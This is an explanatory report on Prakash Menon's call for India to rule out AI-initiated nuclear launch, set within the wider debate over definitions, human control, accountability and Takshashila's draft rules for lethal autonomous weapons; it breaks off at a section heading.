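# Prakash Menon on autonomous weapons, human control and arms control

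## Who Prakash Menon is and what the argument over autonomous weapons is about

Prakash Menon is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army and a former Military Adviser to India's government who writes on strategy and nuclear weapons. In May 2023 he called on the government to declare that artificial intelligence (AI) would never launch India's nuclear weapons on its own. His call concerns one part of a larger international argument over autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. Since 2014 states have debated in Geneva whether to prohibit such weapons, regulate them, or leave them to the existing law of war. Menon's colleagues have published proposals on that larger question and India's government has taken a position on it, but neither is evidence of what Menon himself thinks.

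Menon joined the army in 1972 and served for nearly forty years. He commanded counter-insurgency operations in Kashmir, held a senior staff post in Northern Command, which ran operations in Jammu and Kashmir, and headed the National Defence College in New Delhi, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Lt General (Dr) Prakash Menon*. He has a doctorate from Madras University, with a thesis on limited war and nuclear deterrence between India and Pakistan. His book *The Strategy Trap* is also about the two countries "under the nuclear shadow", in the words of its subtitle.

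He retired from the army in 2011 but stayed in government as Military Adviser in the National Security Council Secretariat, the staff that supports India's top security body. The Toda Peace Institute's *Prakash Menon* lists him as Military Adviser from May 2011 to 2017, but Takshashila says he became an Officer on Special Duty in the same secretariat in 2015, so Toda probably counted two jobs as one.

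How close those jobs brought him to nuclear decisions is disputed. The strategist Bharat Karnad, who served on the group that drafted India's nuclear doctrine, maintains that no Military Adviser has ever taken part in nuclear decision-making. Karnad (2023) presents this as common knowledge while attacking Menon's columns in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, so he is hardly a neutral source. His claim is still a reason not to read the columns as disclosures from someone inside the nuclear chain of command.

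After leaving government, Menon joined the Takshashila Institution, a policy research and teaching organisation in Bangalore, which announced his appointment in *Gen Prakash Menon is Takshashila's first Director of Strategic Studies*. Its staff profile still lists him in that post. He also writes a weekly column for ThePrint, an Indian news site.

### One attack, step by step

The simplest way to see what makes a weapon autonomous is to follow a single attack. A loitering munition, such as Israel's Harop, is an armed drone that waits over an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Suppose a crew launches one over a stretch of road where they expect enemy tanks.

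The drone's sensors first pick out a moving object from the background, which is called detection. Software then compares the object's shape or heat with stored patterns and classifies it as a tank or a bus, which is called identification. The next step, before any strike, is the decision, which involves much more than a correct label. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to weigh questions such as whether the tank is a lawful target at that moment, whether its crew is trying to surrender, and whether a strike would harm people nearby out of proportion to the military gain.

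There are three levels of human control over this sequence. With a person "in the loop", the drone stops after identification, sends back a picture and waits for approval. With a person "on the loop", the drone attacks unless a supervisor cancels, so a supervisor's inattention has the same effect as approval. With the person "out of the loop", the crew does nothing after launching the drone, perhaps hours before the strike, and nobody sees the target before the drone hits it. The last two kinds of drone both count as autonomous weapon systems because they can complete an attack with no further human action.

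The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons only by their autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, as Madhavan (2025) explains in *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*. Adya Madhavan is a researcher at Takshashila, and LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems, the term used in Geneva for autonomous weapons that can kill. In the Red Cross definition, selecting a target covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it, and attacking it covers any use of force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. A drone that flies itself home but leaves the choice of target to a person is not an autonomous weapon under this definition.

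*India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, draws the line elsewhere. It defines these systems as needing "limited to no intervention" by an operator, which could include weapons that still wait for a human click. Shivane (2026), another retired Indian lieutenant general, complains that people often fail to separate automation from autonomy at all. The distinction is awkward for a landmine, which fires on a trigger with no person involved. Madhavan calls it a primitive autonomous weapon, though one that cannot move or search for targets.

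States have no agreed legal definition, and their proposals lie far apart. Bhatt and Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compare several:

- Eleven countries, among them Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, proposed in 2021 to cover any weapon that identifies and engages targets without human intervention, in response to triggers in its environment.
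- France proposed weapons that can modify their own programming and set their own objectives.
- China, in 2018, described fully autonomous weapons that nobody can stop once deployed.
- Russia, in 2022, described weapons that do not yet exist on the battlefield.

These differences determine which weapons a ban would cover. A ban using China's wording would not cover the drone over the road as long as its crew could call it back, and one using Russia's would not cover any weapon now in any arsenal. Madhavan observes that states able to build such weapons tend to prefer the high thresholds, which leave them the most freedom, while states without the technology tend to prefer the low ones. She also doubts that a precise definition has to come first, since campaigns against landmines and biological weapons began before anyone had settled the formal wording.

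It is hard to establish whether an autonomous weapon has already killed someone. Madhavan cites a UN report suggesting that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have hunted down soldiers in Libya without a human command, but Turkey denied it and the report was tentative. More recently, the security strategist Matthew Rosenquist claimed in a Help Net Security opinion piece, *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), that a Russian drone's AI had picked its own target. Because autonomy lies in a weapon's software, a strike that a person approved can look identical from the ground to one that nobody approved. Inspectors checking whether a state was keeping to a treaty would face the same difficulty.

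### Meaningful human control

Most governments in the debate accept that people must keep some control over weapons. This is usually called meaningful human control, which means that a person must have enough information, time and power to decide on, and answer for, each use of force. Madhavan traces it to Article 36, an advocacy group that wants rules on how predictable and transparent a weapon is, how capable its user is, and who is accountable for it. Governments still disagree about what the phrase means. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain also speaks of "context-appropriate human involvement". Madhavan suspects that some of the professed consensus is a negotiating gambit, because several of the same states are working hard on autonomous systems.

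The word "meaningful" is there because a person can be in the loop and still control very little. Madhavan's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored people in Gaza as potential targets. Officially, it only supported human decisions, but unnamed sources described the human check as a rubber stamp that took about twenty seconds per target. If they are right, humans approved every strike with almost no judgment of their own.

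Part of the trouble is psychological. In *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* (2026), Dhruva Shaw, a research assistant at the Indian defence think tank CENJOWS, describes automation bias as operators' tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems and disregard information that contradicts them. Shaw attributes this weakness to the operator rather than the machine, so better hardware alone would not fix it. The trouble also comes partly from how militaries now divide the work. AI pushes sensing, targeting and elements of judgment deeper into the weapon, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Before an officer sees a target on a screen, software may already have selected it from a thousand objects.

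The reverse can happen too. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon for ten minutes over a patch of sea where the only ship is an enemy warship may know better what it will hit than an officer who approves a list of names at twenty seconds each. A person's position in the sequence is therefore a poor measure of control on its own. Control also depends on what that person knew, how long they had, and whether they could have stopped the attack.

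### Who answers when no person chose the target

If the drone in the road example were remotely piloted and hit a bus, a person would have looked at the bus and fired. *Command and Ctrl* (2016), a brief from the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) in New Delhi, argues that responsibility is easy to attribute where people retain substantial control. When no person chooses the target, responsibility becomes diffuse.

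The commander ordered the mission and picked the area, and can be held responsible if either choice was reckless, but did not choose the bus. The operator followed a lawful order and launched a weapon that had passed its tests. The designer wrote the recognition software, possibly years earlier and in another country, without knowing about this road. The state bought the weapon, approved it and sent it to war. If any of them had not done their part, the bus would be intact. But criminal guilt generally depends on what a person intended or knew, and perhaps none of these people intended to hit a bus or knew that the drone would.

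One answer is that the state is responsible in any case. A government can owe redress for what its forces do even when no individual soldier is guilty, and Madhavan says in her first recommendation that states are ultimately responsible for everything their autonomous weapons do in combat. Distance between the person and the victim is not new either. Artillery crews have long fired at places they cannot see, and armies have court-martialled commanders for reckless orders without asking who pulled the trigger.

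This only partly solves the problem, because a state can pay compensation but nobody goes on trial, and the prospect of a trial is one of the things that makes an officer careful. The artillery comparison also weakens as the weapon takes over more of the choice, since a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, while a loitering drone picks its own aiming point from whatever comes down the road. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, call the existing norms contested and incomplete. They look for remedies in limits built into a weapon's design and oversight throughout its life, as well as in human control at the moment of attack. Such remedies are meant to fix each person's duties before the launch, when someone can still be held to them.

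### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The main forum for this debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states discuss limits on particular conventional weapons. Its protocols each cover a separate subject. Protocol I forbids weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body, and Protocol V requires states to clear unexploded munitions after a war. A rule on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. Informal expert meetings on the subject began in 2014. In 2016 the treaty's members settled the mandate of a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. India chaired the 2017 discussions. Observer states, international organisations and campaigners may attend, but only the treaty's members make decisions, and they do so by consensus. As Bhatt and Bharadwaj explain, one member's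 dissent is enough to reject a proposal. If a member keeps objecting to a passage, the others must drop it or weaken it until that member stops objecting.

The texts the group does agree on tend to be general. In 2019 it issued eleven guiding principles, one of which affirms that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons as it does to all others. That principle is worth having in writing, but it leaves open whether existing law is enough or whether states need a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that, unlike a political declaration, obliges those who join it.

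The UN General Assembly, by contrast, votes by majority. In December 2023 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 states in favour, four against and eleven abstaining. Under the Geneva group's consensus rule, a single treaty member could have blocked it. There is still a serious case for consensus, because Assembly resolutions are often not binding, whereas the countries building these weapons sit in the Geneva group, and a text they have all accepted is more likely to change what they do. But the rule also lets a state veto limits on a weapon it intends to build.

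### What Menon has published on the subject

Menon's known writing that bears on machines and the decision to kill is short. Karnad's blog post of 19 May 2023 supplies the dates of two columns in ThePrint:

- 4 April 2023: *Should India make tactical nukes to counter China?*, by Menon, on smaller nuclear weapons for battlefield use. It matters here only as background to his view of nuclear doctrine.
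- 16 May 2023: *India should declare that AI will not be used to autonomously launch nuclear weapons*, by Menon. This is his one known piece directly about AI and the use of weapons.

Other people at Takshashila, or documents without an established author, account for the institution's work on autonomous weapons more broadly:

- 6 June 2025: *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*, by Madhavan alone.
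- An undated episode of the podcast All Things Policy, in which Shobhankita Reddy interviews Madhavan about that paper. Menon is not one of the speakers.
- 12 November 2025: the Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (2025), a set of draft rules. Who wrote it is not clear, so nothing in it can count as Menon's view.

No known column, paper, talk or podcast by Menon addresses a ban on conventional autonomous weapons. He may well have mentioned one in passing, since he writes a weekly column and the Takshashila Institution's *Advanced Military Technologies* credits him with eleven of the twelve recent commentaries it lists.

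## Menon's case for keeping AI away from the nuclear launch decision

In a column ThePrint published on 16 May 2023, twenty-five years after India's 1998 nuclear tests, Menon writes that India should declare that it will not use AI to launch nuclear weapons autonomously. He adds that the United States has already made such an announcement and that the two countries might cooperate on the matter. The proposal takes up three sentences near the end of the column, which is mostly about how India's arsenal could survive an attack. Menon never explains how the declaration follows from the rest, so readers have to infer the argument from his premises.

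### From no first use to a human decision

Menon starts from India's nuclear doctrine, which he wants to keep. As he describes it, the doctrine gives nuclear weapons only a political use. India holds them to deter other nuclear powers and does not count on them to win battles. This fits India's declared policy of no first use, which means using nuclear weapons only in retaliation. China is the only other nuclear-armed country to have renounced first use, according to an October 2026 report by the Indian news agency IANS.

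A country that will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation needs weapons that can survive an attack, and Menon worries that new technology makes this harder. Better surveillance and faster, more accurate missiles threaten the weapons. A cyber attack could paralyse communications just before a strike on the leaders who would order retaliation. His remedies are mostly physical. He would give missile submarines priority over land-based missiles, and land-based missiles priority over aircraft. He would also have two or perhaps three separate leadership groups, ideally two underground and one in the air, so that somebody with authority survives.

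Menon dismisses the "bolt from the blue", a surprise strike outside any crisis that destroys India's whole arsenal. He argues that it would be hard to carry out and that the smoke and fallout could ruin the subcontinent and even China. He also thinks nobody can predict how nuclear powers will react once they have begun using nuclear weapons on each other, because fear and misperception will take over. He makes this last point against low-yield weapons, but it is also relevant to AI.

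Put together, the argument would run roughly like this:

1. India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation.
2. It therefore needs weapons and leaders that survive an attack more than it needs to fire within minutes.
3. What a machine would mainly add to the launch decision is speed.
4. A machine could also launch by mistake, in conditions that nobody has ever observed.
5. India therefore loses little by ruling out autonomous launch, and can say so in public.

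The first step and the emphasis on survival in the second are Menon's. The third and fourth steps are a reconstruction. Menon closes with the more general point that India must not let the promises of machines overwhelm human wisdom.

Two false alarms show why the fourth step matters. In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistakenly reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it up the chain. In 1995 a Russian radar station mistook a scientific rocket off Norway for an attack, and President Boris Yeltsin, with the nuclear briefcase in front of him, suspected a mistake and waited. The Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't* raises the possibility that both would have ended differently if AI had determined the response. A machine might have done as well as Petrov, but *Global Governance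 of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, points out that there is very little data on which to train or test one, and good results in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis.

No first use gives some protection against false alarms even without a promise about AI. If India waits until a nuclear weapon has exploded, a false report of incoming missiles should not be enough to make it fire. The doctrine and the declaration also support each other, because a state that plans to absorb a first strike has little reason to automate its reply.

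One reason to automate the launch decision is that an enemy might otherwise hope to prevent retaliation by killing everyone entitled to order it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to deal with that danger. A public promise never to automate could encourage such an attack. Menon does not discuss this danger, but his extra leadership groups would address it with people instead of software. If India had no such groups, the promise would be riskier.

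Menon's only reasons for declaring any of this, rather than simply practising it, are the American precedent and the chance of cooperation. A reader commenting under Karnad's blog post complained that the only reason in the column was that the Americans had done it, which is nearly right as a description of the three sentences. India has a tradition of such gestures. *India and the policy of no first use of nuclear weapons* quotes General K. Sundarji, an early Indian nuclear strategist, who wrote in 1996 that for a mature power like India "a unilateral declaration of no first use should be axiomatic".

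### What the promise would leave permitted

The declaration would cover only the last step, the launch, so AI could still sort satellite images, look for enemy submarines, defend communications networks and list possible responses. Menon wants some of these uses. He describes India's challenge as developing the new technologies and building them into its arsenal, and he expects AI to play a major role in protecting command and control.

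Keeping AI away from the launch decision leaves a good deal of danger in place. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems can worsen human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. A human still gives the order in all these cases. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), adds that commanders under pressure may receive a menu of options that an algorithm has written and that omits the more creative ways out. He also fears that autonomous conventional weapons could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke a nuclear response. Kimball asserts that India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details.

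A leader with six minutes to decide and a screen showing three options, all of them strikes, would still satisfy Menon's declaration. This is the same problem of meaningful human control, with far higher stakes. A no-first-use policy eases the time pressure, at least for India, but doesn't give the leader any options besides strikes.

### Karnad's reply

Bharat Karnad wrote a scathing reply three days after the column appeared. He argues that AI is so new that nobody yet knows what militaries will do with it. In his view, the leading powers are cautious for that reason, whereas Menon is sure of the drawbacks without showing any technical knowledge. Karnad adds that if India renounced AI now, it would give up leverage before acquiring it, and other countries would not follow because India has less influence than its moralists imagine.

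Most of his evidence is historical:

- Jawaharlal Nehru campaigned against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and India signed the 1963 test ban treaty. This left it with underground tests, which cost far more.
- Nehru also hesitated after India could produce plutonium in 1964. Had India tested quickly, Karnad believes, it would have entered the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power.
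- Morarji Desai, prime minister in the late 1970s, wanted to abolish the weapons capability altogether, and a senior official had to head him off.
- In 1998 Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced a voluntary halt to testing, although, in Karnad's account, officials had warned him that the hydrogen bomb test had failed.
- The 2008 nuclear deal with the United States put many Indian reactors under international safeguards and so reduced the material available for warheads.

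Karnad also suggests that this kind of writing earns retired officers invitations and think-tank posts abroad, but that doesn't affect whether the proposal is sound.

The main problem with Karnad's reply is that it attacks a proposal Menon did not make. Karnad says Menon wants AI to play no part in India's nuclear forces or the systems behind them. But the headline of Menon's column mentions only autonomous launch, and in the text Menon asks for AI in the modernised arsenal. Karnad also says Menon promised that India's gesture would be a beacon to other countries and confirm its moral stature. The column, as reposted by the Asia Centre Bangalore, contains no such promise and presents India as following the United States.

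Some of Karnad's reply still applies to the narrower proposal. India would give up the ability to launch without a human decision, and Karnad never explains why India would want that ability. His historical cases are mostly about restraint that stopped India from testing a weapon or making material for one, whereas a promise about launch authority would not stop any research. The 1998 moratorium is a better comparison, since it too was unilateral and voluntary, and India's delegate at the UN reaffirmed it in October 2026. Karnad is right that such promises can outlive the circumstances in which a government made them.

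In response to Prakash Menon's earlier column on tactical weapons, Karnad argues that India quietly abandoned massive retaliation for a more flexible strategy years ago. He cites Shivshankar Menon, a former National Security Adviser, as saying that India might use nuclear weapons first in some situations. If that is right, the first step of the reconstruction above fails, because a state that might fire first can gain from speed. India publicly restated its policy of no first use in October 2026 and offered to make it legally binding, but its war plans may not match its public position.

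No reply by Menon to Karnad is known.

### What governments have promised since

Menon does not name the American announcement he had in mind. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France say they have long had a similar policy, which promises human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision. This is wider than Menon's declaration because "informing" covers at least some of the warning and intelligence that reaches a leader.

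On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was closer in scope to Menon's argument, and it also brought in China, the rival he expects to matter most to India over the coming decade.

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demands human control and oversight of the entire command, control and communications system for nuclear weapons, including any AI inside it. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", which is almost exactly what Menon had asked of India.

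The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. Israel and North Korea were among those against. RSIS reports the reasons that several of the others gave:

- The United States, Britain and France voted against because the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to these systems.
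- Russia voted against because it wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first.
- China abstained, on grounds similar to the Western ones.
- Pakistan abstained because the text left out risks beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run them.

India also abstained. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), its Permanent Mission to the UN told the Assembly that AI in nuclear command was a very complex subject on which states did not yet share an understanding of the basic concepts. It added that AI could improve these systems and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, Ballawar (2026) sees a further motive, a worry that the text neglects the security of nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That worry would be typical of India, but its explanation of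 this vote does not mention it.

Calls for firmer commitments have continued in 2026. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal and ideally binding commitment, and to discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported that on 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked nuclear-armed states, which did not attend, to keep the weapons under human control.

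### Whether India has made the declaration

India has come close to Menon's position. Explaining its abstention in November 2025, it said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". Ballawar notes that Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri repeated this statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 24 February 2026. According to IANS, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for India at the UN, said on 19 October 2026 that India supported the principle that humans should make such decisions.

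The Indian government now says publicly most of what Menon wanted it to say, though there is no sign that his column influenced this. Its wording still differs from his. Under India's wording, a leader who switched on an automatic retaliation system in a crisis could claim that a human had already made the decision. Menon's wording would not allow that, because it rules out autonomous launch itself. India has also put its formula inside longer statements on other matters, and no separate declaration or published change of doctrine is known. Tewari's offer to turn India's undertakings into multilateral law covered no first use and non-use against states without nuclear weapons, but not the principle about human decisions.

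Prakash Menon would leave India's nuclear doctrine unchanged, since he ends by insisting that it must endure. Another retired Indian officer, Rear Admiral Raja Menon (2026), argues that technology is undermining the credibility of India's deterrent and that the doctrine's 2003 wording needs revisiting.

### Whether anyone could check

Probably nobody could strictly verify that a state keeps AI out of its nuclear launch decision. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test and satellites can count missile silos, but a launch procedure that runs on software can't be observed from outside until someone uses it. Inspectors would need access to the most secret system a nuclear state owns. The state would refuse, with some reason, because whatever they learned could help an enemy disable it. Even if inspectors got in and confirmed that a human controlled the decision, a software update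 the following week could remove that control.

India has used this sort of argument against others' promises. In the same set of explanations in November 2025, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN objected that a moratorium on producing fissile material is "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", unlike a treaty. That description would also fit a unilateral declaration on AI, and it fits no first use, India's declared policy for more than two decades.

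Rivals do not fully believe that policy either. In the Takshashila Institution's *No first use, for us and for all*, Menon's colleague Nitin Pai concedes that strategists in Beijing have doubts, and that an adversary will always suspect such a declaration is cover for a surprise attack. In Pai's view, the fear of unacceptable damage is what counts. The promise about AI is easier to believe in one respect, because few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them.

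Outsiders could at least look for signs that a state does not need automatic launch. India already sponsors a yearly UN resolution calling for nuclear weapons to be taken off hair-trigger alert. A promise by India not to automate launch would be more credible if its own weapons visibly needed hours of human work before launch, or if there were evidence of leadership groups that could survive an attack, as Menon recommends. The Takshashila draft rules of November 2025 go further than Menon did and would keep autonomous weapons out of every country's nuclear force, but they would face the same difficulty with inspection.

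## Rules for human control and accountability in conventional weapons

Menon comes closest to discussing conventional autonomous weapons in a February 2024 column about drones for ThePrint. Menon (2024), in *India can be a major drone hub*, asks whether India should have spent part of the money for 31 large American MQ-9B drones on making smaller ones at home. Small drones can swarm a ship or a tank and overwhelm its defences, so he wants "a healthy mix of both large and small drones". He is encouraged by a government laboratory in Hyderabad that demonstrated a swarm in 2021 and had moved on to a "gun on drone" and an underwater autonomous vehicle. Besides money, he thinks India lacks "the ability to take risks, accept losses, and unleash creativity", where "losses" seems to mean failed projects rather than casualties.

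Unfortunately, the column contains nothing about who decides to fire. This question is especially hard for swarms because one operator can't inspect the targets of a hundred drones at once. Menon is enthusiastic about swarms, but he did not write that he accepts machine targeting, and his 2023 column on nuclear launch does not call for human approval of every drone strike. The Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* page lists no other piece by him on drones.

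For actual rules, readers have to turn to the Takshashila Institution's November 2025 draft. Takshashila is Menon's institution, but he is not known to have written the draft. Much of the reasoning behind it is in Madhavan's paper from five months earlier.

### Why Takshashila does not expect a ban

Madhavan compares autonomous weapons with four kinds of weapon that states have already restricted. These are her ratings on four of her six factors:

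| Weapon | Military utility | Strategic demand | Ease of verification | Norms against use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | High | High | High | High | Limits on spread |
| Chemical | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Ban |
| Biological | Low | Low | Very low | High | Ban |
| Landmines | Medium | Low | High | High | Ban |
| Autonomous, for states that have or may build them | High | High | Low | Low | None yet |

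She also rates how horrible people find each weapon, but all five score high, so that factor can't explain why some bans succeeded. Verification doesn't explain much either, since states banned biological weapons even though compliance is very hard to check. The explanation depends mostly on military utility. States gave up weapons they could do without, but those able to build autonomous weapons think they need them.

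The column on norms is less convincing. Madhavan rates the norms against chemical weapons and landmines as they stand now, decades after campaigns and treaties helped to create those norms. A low score for autonomous weapons may partly reflect the fact that nobody has banned them yet.

Her other reasons are practical. AI is a dual-use technology, so limits on the underlying software would also affect medicine and industry, and outsiders cannot easily tell what a state is developing AI for. She also doubts China's professed support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. She thinks China has strong incentives to build them and could share them with Pakistan. She therefore wants an agreement that governs use in combat but does not restrict India's research.

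Madhavan expects some restraint from the armed forces themselves. A weapon that hits the wrong target can cause unwanted escalation or waste a chance to hit an important one, so commanders will want weapons that do what they intend. This is probably true of a careful military in a limited conflict, but less so of one that is losing.

### What the six articles would require

Most definitions cover only weapons that complete an attack alone. A state can keep a weapon outside them by requiring a human click at the end, even if software has done everything before it. Article 1 of the Takshashila Institution's draft would close this gap by making human oversight a condition for using a weapon with autonomous capabilities, so that oversight no longer exempts the weapon from the rules. The draft goes further than Madhavan's working definition, which leaves out weapons that need a person's final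 authorisation.

Article 2 limits how long and how far these weapons may operate. For high-risk systems, people must control the whole process from identifying the target to the strike, and must be able to stop it. Someone must also oversee functions other than targeting, so that the chain of accountability has no gaps. The draft introduces the term "autonomy cascade" for the danger that militaries automate one task after another until nobody supervises a step that needs it.

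Article 3 allows no autonomy in attacks by weapons that can loiter for prolonged periods. A weapon that can loiter only briefly may navigate and identify targets by itself, but a named operator still controls the strike. The article also restricts autonomy in weapons with large explosive payloads. It gives no figures for loitering time or payload size.

The limit on loitering comes from Madhavan, who argues that a drone with more range and endurance will meet more things it could mistake for its target. She calls the risk "directly proportional" to the ability to loiter, but it could rise faster than that. Suppose a truck can drive at 40 km/h and nobody is watching it. After *t* hours it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 40*t* kilometres, an area of about 5,000*t*² square kilometres. That is 314 square kilometres after fifteen minutes and 31,400 after two and a half hours, so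 ten times the delay gives a hundred times the area in which the drone could mistake another truck for its target. Roads would shrink both areas, but the second would still be much larger.

Article 4 keeps autonomous weapons away from nuclear strike forces. Article 5 then asks for separate rules by environment:

- On land, the weapon must coordinate directly with its operators to confirm a target, and also to recognise a surrender. Soldiers surrender with gestures such as raised hands or a white flag, which a machine could easily misread.
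- At sea, people must oversee every lethal action, above all by submarines and other craft that stay out for long periods. This may be the hardest rule to obey, because ordinary radio barely penetrates seawater and a submerged drone would have to come up, or raise an antenna, to ask.
- In the air, a designated operator must confirm attacks where a commander might hold fire to avoid escalation.

Under Article 6, India would advocate a legally binding treaty only after these principles had spread widely. Its government also calls a treaty premature. Madhavan expects binding rules only after armies have used such weapons extensively in combat. Her own ratings weigh against waiting that long, because by then more states would own the weapons and know exactly how useful they were, which is her main reason for thinking a ban unlikely today. Heavy civilian casualties could increase support for a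 ban, as they did with landmines, but relying on that would mean waiting for many civilians to be harmed.

### A loitering munition with a range of 1,000 km

In July 2026 the Indian Army was looking for a weapon that would seriously test these rules. According to The Week's *Indian Army on the hunt for its next big AI-powered weapon* (2026), the artillery wants a one-way attack drone that can hit targets up to 1,000 km away. It must fly at 400 km/h or more, carry a 25 kg warhead and use AI for targeting even without satellite navigation such as GPS. The headline suggests a kill radius of 50 metres, which would cover slightly more than a football pitch. It isn't clear whether the army wants "AI-enabled targeting" to mean that the drone recognises a target a person has chosen or that it finds its own.

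At the minimum speed a full-range flight takes two and a half hours. Applied to a strike on a missile launcher mounted on a truck, the draft rules would work roughly like this:

1. Before launch, the commander names an operator and sets the area and the period in which the drone may attack.
2. On the way, the drone may navigate by itself, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored images.
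3. Near the target, its software may pick out likely launchers and send back pictures.
4. The operator confirms that one of them is the launcher, looks for civilians and signs of surrender, and approves or refuses the strike.
5. The operator can still call it off until the last moment.

Approval when the drone takes off would not be enough, because the launcher could have driven 100 km by the time the drone arrived. The operator needs a current picture, which requires a working link to the drone. The link can work without GPS, which only gives the drone its position, but an enemy that jams one will probably try to jam the other.

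Distance is a problem even without jamming. The horizon limits a direct radio link to about 4.1 kilometres times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. The army wants the drone to fly above 5,000 metres, and at that height the limit is roughly 290 kilometres. For most of a full-range flight, the operator would therefore depend on a satellite or a relay aircraft, which the enemy could also attack.

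The draft has no article on what happens when the drone loses its link to the operator, but the other articles imply an answer. A person has to control the strike whether or not this counts as a long-loitering weapon, so a drone that can't reach its operator may not attack the truck. It could circle until contact returned. It probably couldn't fly home from beyond the halfway point, so if contact never returned it would have to crash somewhere harmless. This is a serious military disadvantage, because jamming would become a reliable defence against the weapon. The army presumably wants AI on board partly so that the weapon works despite jamming.

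A more workable rule would treat fixed and moving targets differently. If an operator approves a strike on a radar station and loses contact with the drone 100 km away, the radar will still be there when the drone arrives fifteen minutes later. A bus may have stopped next to it, but cruise missiles already carry that risk. Approval for a strike on a moving truck should lapse if the operator loses contact. The draft doesn't allow for this distinction because it requires that operators be able to stop any high-risk strike.

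If the link fails, naming the operator doesn't settle who answers for the strike, because an operator who has lost contact with the drone has done nothing wrong. Whoever chose in advance whether the drone would attack or give up when it lost contact should be part of the accountability chain. The manufacturer may be too, since the army plans to buy through a procedure under which industry pays for the research and development. The draft requires a clear chain "in all cases" but leaves the army to work out who is in it.

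### Which weapons the draft would forbid

The Takshashila Institution sorts weapons into three levels of risk, based on how autonomous they are and how much they can destroy:

| Unacceptable risk | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Swarms | Semi-autonomous weapons |
| Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons | Shooters and sensors of autonomous systems |
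| Unpredictable weapons, which keep learning in critical functions after deployment | Fully autonomous non-lethal systems | |

Fully autonomous lethal weapons are considered an unacceptable risk here, yet several of the articles set rules for deploying lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These rules would be unnecessary if "unacceptable" meant forbidden.

The definitions could reconcile the articles with the table. The draft counts a weapon as LAWS if it has the *capacity* to select targets and use lethal force without human oversight, even if no one uses it that way. The articles could then govern weapons that have this capacity but work under supervision, while the table rules out using them unsupervised. This policy is coherent and probably intended. But it would ban some uses and regulate the rest, and the draft never says that "unacceptable" means banned, only that an outright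 ban on LAWS is unlikely.

Even on this reading, the table handles the army's munition badly. When an operator approves each strike, the drone seems semi-autonomous and therefore only medium risk. Article 2 requires control over the whole process only for high-risk systems, so its strictest requirement would not apply. If the operator switched to a mode in which the drone attacked by itself, it would jump two levels to unacceptable risk. Its legal status would depend on a software setting that nobody outside the unit could see.

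Some of the table's other rankings are odd. A fully autonomous surveillance drone that can't hurt anyone ranks above a missile that kills when a person presses a button. The table also rates swarms as high risk regardless of what they carry. None of this would be hard to fix, but a government could not adopt the table as it stands.

### The argument from speed

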